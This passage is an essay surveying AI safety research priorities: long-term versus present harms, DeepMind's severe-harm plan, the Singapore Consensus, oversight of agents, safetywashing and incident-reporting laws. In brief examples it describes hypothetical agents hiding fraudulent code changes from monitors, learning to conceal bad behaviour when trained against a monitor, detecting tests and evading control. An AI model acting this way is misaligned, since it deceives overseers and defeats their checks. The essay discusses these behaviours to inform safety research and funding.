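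The lists do not specify how much money each side should get. Russell and colleagues compared long-term research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely. The comparison supports spending something, but it doesn't settle the amount, because a research funder has to guess the likelihood of disaster, while a homeowner can look up how often houses burn down. The split is therefore a judgement, like the weights that Steinhardt gave his anchors. Dividing a budget also lets each side ignore the other, although not everyone did. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long-term agenda, treats many of its topics as approaches to the broader priorities of Russell and colleagues, and argues that "AI safety" should cover harms of any size.

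MIRI hedged by dividing its research between two guesses about how advanced AI would work, rather than between present and future harms. One programme dealt with theory, such as how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. The other, which Taylor and colleagues set out in 2016, assumed that advanced systems would resemble existing machine-learning systems. Companies later built their most capable systems with machine learning, as the second programme assumed, but MIRI moved away from both programmes. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

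### Planning back from severe harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, defined as incidents that significantly damage humanity. For most other risks, it recommends an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which a company releases a product in stages, watches for problems and tightens its safeguards in response. This strategy is appropriate for risks such as self-driving car crashes, but nobody can wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

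Shah and colleagues use distant dangers to design tests that researchers can run this year. They begin with a plausible route to disaster, such as criminals using a model to shut down a power grid. Researchers work out which abilities the criminals would need from the model, design tests for those abilities and set a score at which the danger becomes real. They forecast when models will reach that score so that they can prepare safeguards in time. A separate team then tries to break the safeguards. This team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because real attackers might put in much more effort.

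The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. In the simplest safety case, developers argue that the model could not cause severe harm even if someone wanted it to. In 2025 Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working for misaligned models. A similar argument is already failing for misuse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that people will misuse their models for biological weapons, and some say the same of cyberattacks.

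Their plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which they consider plausible by 2030. They defer dangers that depend on abilities nobody can yet foresee. Deferring these dangers relies on an assumption they call approximate continuity, which is that AI's general abilities will not jump far ahead without a similar jump in computing power or research effort. If the assumption holds, researchers should be able to anticipate new dangers before they arise.

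But even continuous progress can be too fast for researchers to build safeguards in time. Suppose they can always foresee a danger one generation of models ahead, and a safeguard takes six months to build. They finish six months early if a generation lasts a year, but three months late if AI speeds up research until a generation lasts three months. Shah and colleagues would use AI to speed up safety research as well, but they acknowledge that in the long run it might speed up capability research more.

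They put off work on goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use. One reason was that AI seemed poor at learning new skills from a few examples, which the ARC-AGI puzzles test. Later models have improved greatly on the first version of those puzzles, so the decision already needs to be reconsidered. The improvement does not show that a model's goals will drift, but it weakens one reason for waiting.

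### The evidence dilemma

Anyone preparing for a future danger faces what the first International AI Safety Report (2025) called the evidence dilemma. Early measures based on little evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared.

Shah and colleagues give one historical example against early safety measures and one for them. Airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous, so some rules evidently cost more than they were worth. Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because they could not safely test it. The airline example is weaker because American deregulation mainly freed fares and routes and left safety rules in place, so it shows that regulation can be wasteful but not that early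 safety measures usually are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do, because the choice between acting early and waiting for more evidence is hardest where scientists understand least. These risks can include present harms, and the report finds strong evidence for some of them, including harm from AI-generated media. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the report selects risks by capabilities, so they can differ in how certain they are and when their impacts occur.

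*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also covers both present harms and risks from future systems. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and it combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with the agendas of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. The original edition had three parts, on assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, on societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor had reached a similar conclusion from a very different view of AI's future.

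The 2026 Singapore Consensus groups its priorities for policymakers into seven areas, including sexual abuse images, chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, and loss of control over AI. The science for dealing with abuse images is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. For loss of control, researchers still need tests that work even when a model detects that it is being tested. A programme that funded only new research would therefore do less about abuse images than about loss of control. The Consensus acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them.

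The dilemma is easier to resolve when a measure is reversible and imposes little burden. A government that requires companies to keep records of their agents' actions can drop the rule if the records prove useless, but if it delays the rule, it cannot later recover records that companies never kept. A ban on a whole class of models does more harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so justifying it requires stronger evidence or a much worse possible outcome.

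### Four questions about the supervision study

A funder can ask four questions to check whether the supervision study serves both concerns. Suppose an agent writes a company's accounting software, and the staff can no longer check all the code.

*Does the failure occur now?* This question comes from Amodei and colleagues, who wanted problems that researchers could already study by experiment. The failure does occur now. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts of the Hugging Face attack to read, so they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so their staff may struggle to check both the work and the oversight.

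*Will the failure persist as models improve?* Hendrycks and colleagues used a similar test to choose their problems. In this case, the failure probably will persist. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens. Their example is a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A more capable agent might also explain its work more clearly, so the difficulty might not rise in step with capability, but the staff would still have to check that the explanation is true.

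Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments address whether the remedy would work with a weaker supervisor. As a remedy, Shah and colleagues favour amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge other AI. For example, developers could train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If one copy hid a fraudulent payment in 5,000 lines of accounting code, the other could direct the judge to the three lines that mattered, so the judge would only have to recognise the fraud.

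If the second copy is misaligned, it might not report a misaligned agent. The judge might also make the same mistake repeatedly, even on simple questions. Shah and colleagues recognise both problems and think people could oversee a moderately more capable system this way, but perhaps not a superintelligence.

An invented example shows how much oversight depends on the staff who review the accounting agent's changes. The agent makes 10,000 changes in a month, 20 of them harmful. An automatic monitor passes the 200 most suspicious changes to the staff, including 18 of the harmful ones. If the staff recognise every harmful change they see, they catch 18 of the 20, or 90%. If the code is so difficult that they recognise only half, they catch 9, or 45%. In that case, a monitor that passed on all 20 would raise the number caught only to 10, while helping the staff understand the code could raise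 it to 18.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out that safety research can make models more capable in general, an effect they call a capabilities externality, which might lead to dangerous systems sooner. For example, training a model on people's preferences can simply make it more intelligent, because users prefer intelligent answers. They recommend measuring both safety and general ability before and after the work, to see whether safety has improved more than it would have anyway.

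Suppose two methods each raise the share of hidden faults that a monitor detects from 60% to 75%. The first leaves the monitor's score on general tests at 70, while the second raises it to 80. Ordinary models that score 80 already detect 74% of the faults, so almost all of the second method's improvement would have come with the next ordinary model. General progress would not have produced the first method's 15-point safety gain.

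The supervision study could resemble either method. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed training agents that see their reward only some of the time, and wrote that this would probably help reinforcement learning in general. A better way to judge an agent's code is also a better way to train the agent to write code. A funder could reduce this effect on capabilities by paying for monitors that detect faults and keeping their results out of training. Shah and colleagues give another reason to consider this, because an agent trained against a monitor might learn to hide its bad behaviour.

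Hendrycks and Mazeika also mention the risk that safety work gives companies false confidence and leads them to release a model early, but a benchmark of general ability cannot measure that risk.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

People who rank AI risks differently can still work together. In his 2018 paper, Baum proposed a reconciliation between presentists and futurists. He thought a more important division was between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its intellectual interest. Presentist and futurist societalists could both encourage AI researchers to care about social consequences, do technical work that would make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover all AI.

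Baum also thought it would often be best to emphasise near-term AI in practice, because researchers and policymakers are more interested in it. This emphasis gives futurists a way to get measures adopted. But presentists could reasonably suspect that futurists would abandon them once there was a more direct way to address long-term AI, and futurists could find that the most popular measures did little to reduce the risks from advanced systems.

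Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns are connected, since decisions about present systems affect how well society can deal with later ones. For instance, a regulator that investigates biased hiring software recruits technical staff and learns how to get records from a company. Both could help it investigate an AI agent later. But this benefit is not automatic, because a team of employment lawyers might be little help with an agent that breaks into computers.

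In 2021 Stix and Maas suggested that the two communities could cooperate through an "incompletely theorized agreement". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this term in the 1990s for cases where people accept the same decision for different reasons. For example, judges can agree on a ruling without agreeing on a general theory of law.

A law on reporting incidents could win support in the same way. It might give companies 15 days to tell a regulator when their AI system has seriously harmed someone or has acted outside the limits its operators set, including during tests. Someone who works on wrongful arrests would support the law because it could reveal more cases like Robert Williams's. A safety researcher would want early signs that agents were evading control. An engineer who thinks superintelligence is impossible might want to learn from other companies' mistakes. The 2026 Singapore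 Consensus lists shared incident reporting among the few measures that apply to all seven of its policy areas.

Those who agree on the law could still disagree over the details. If "seriously harmed" meant only death or injury, the law would not cover people whom a biased program had kept out of work, and if it applied only to products on sale, it would not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator with ten investigators and a thousand reports would also have to decide which to read first, reopening the argument about priorities. Supporters could avoid some of this by writing both kinds of incident into the law and guaranteeing each a minimum number of investigators.

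They would also disagree about how much the law achieved. Shah and colleagues place incident reporting under the "observe and mitigate" strategy, which they consider insufficient for severe harm. Someone who fears extinction can therefore vote for the law and still think it far too weak. An incompletely theorized agreement helps people pass a particular measure, but they can't use it to decide how much to spend on everything else.

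### Convenient overlaps, misleading benchmarks and missing problems

Researchers have an incentive to claim that their work serves both concerns, because they can then appeal to funders of either. In a 2016 essay, *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence*, Gregory Lewis warned against believing too easily that what is best for one purpose is also best for a very different one. For example, it would be a remarkable coincidence if adversarial examples were the most important problem for both self-driving cars and superintelligence, as a researcher who enjoys studying them might claim. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers that seriously combine ethics and safety, so such claims may not have had much scrutiny from both sides.

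A shared project is not necessarily the best choice for either concern. Suppose a specialised project is worth 100 points to its own side and 10 to the other. One such project for each side gives each a total of 110. Two shared projects, each worth 60 points to each side, would give each side 120, so both would gain from the shared work. If the shared projects were worth only 50 points to each side, the total would be 100, and both would do better with specialised work. This comparison assumes that the second shared project is as useful as the first. A funder should therefore ask for evidence of each benefit separately, because a project that is mediocre for both sides can sound better than it is.

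A second difficulty is that a safety test may mostly measure a model's general capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

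These improvements can still make users safer. A model that knows more medicine, for example, may give fewer dangerous answers. But companies already have commercial reasons to make their models more knowledgeable, so money set aside for safety would probably do more good elsewhere. A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, because a test that produced random scores would have a low correlation too. Researchers also need to show that a better score predicts less harm in use.

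Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can use the more capable models that others will build anyway. Their reply is convincing for most projects, but a strict rule against adding capability could exclude some of the most useful work on supervision, which needs monitors good enough to understand what an agent has done.

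The most serious objection is that combined agendas tend to drop problems that fall under only one of the two concerns. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness and privacy but left both outside their five problems. Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes, in which an AI system does not know that it is causing harm, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. They think ordinary safety engineering can handle most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms or institutions that one company cannot create. These limits are sensible for a developer's technical plan, but they leave out failures like that of the sepsis tool and most of the gradual processes behind accumulative risk.

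The 2026 Singapore Consensus has a much wider range, but it still covers only technical research on general-purpose AI. It excludes narrow systems, which could include a program built only to rank job applicants, and none of its seven policy areas is specifically about discrimination. The four questions have the same bias. A hiring audit can do badly on them if the next generation of software would remove the fault, even though the audit is worthwhile because the fault is costing applicants jobs now. Long-term theory can also do badly, since the difficulty of verifying a self-modifying system may not appear in any product researchers can test.

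A programme can protect work that addresses only one of the two concerns by reserving money for it before looking for overlaps. For example, a funder might give a quarter of its budget to harms from systems already in use, a quarter to problems that only advanced systems would have, and the remaining half to projects that help with both. The exact shares would be arbitrary, but an auditor could apply for money without having to claim that the audit might also help prevent extinction.
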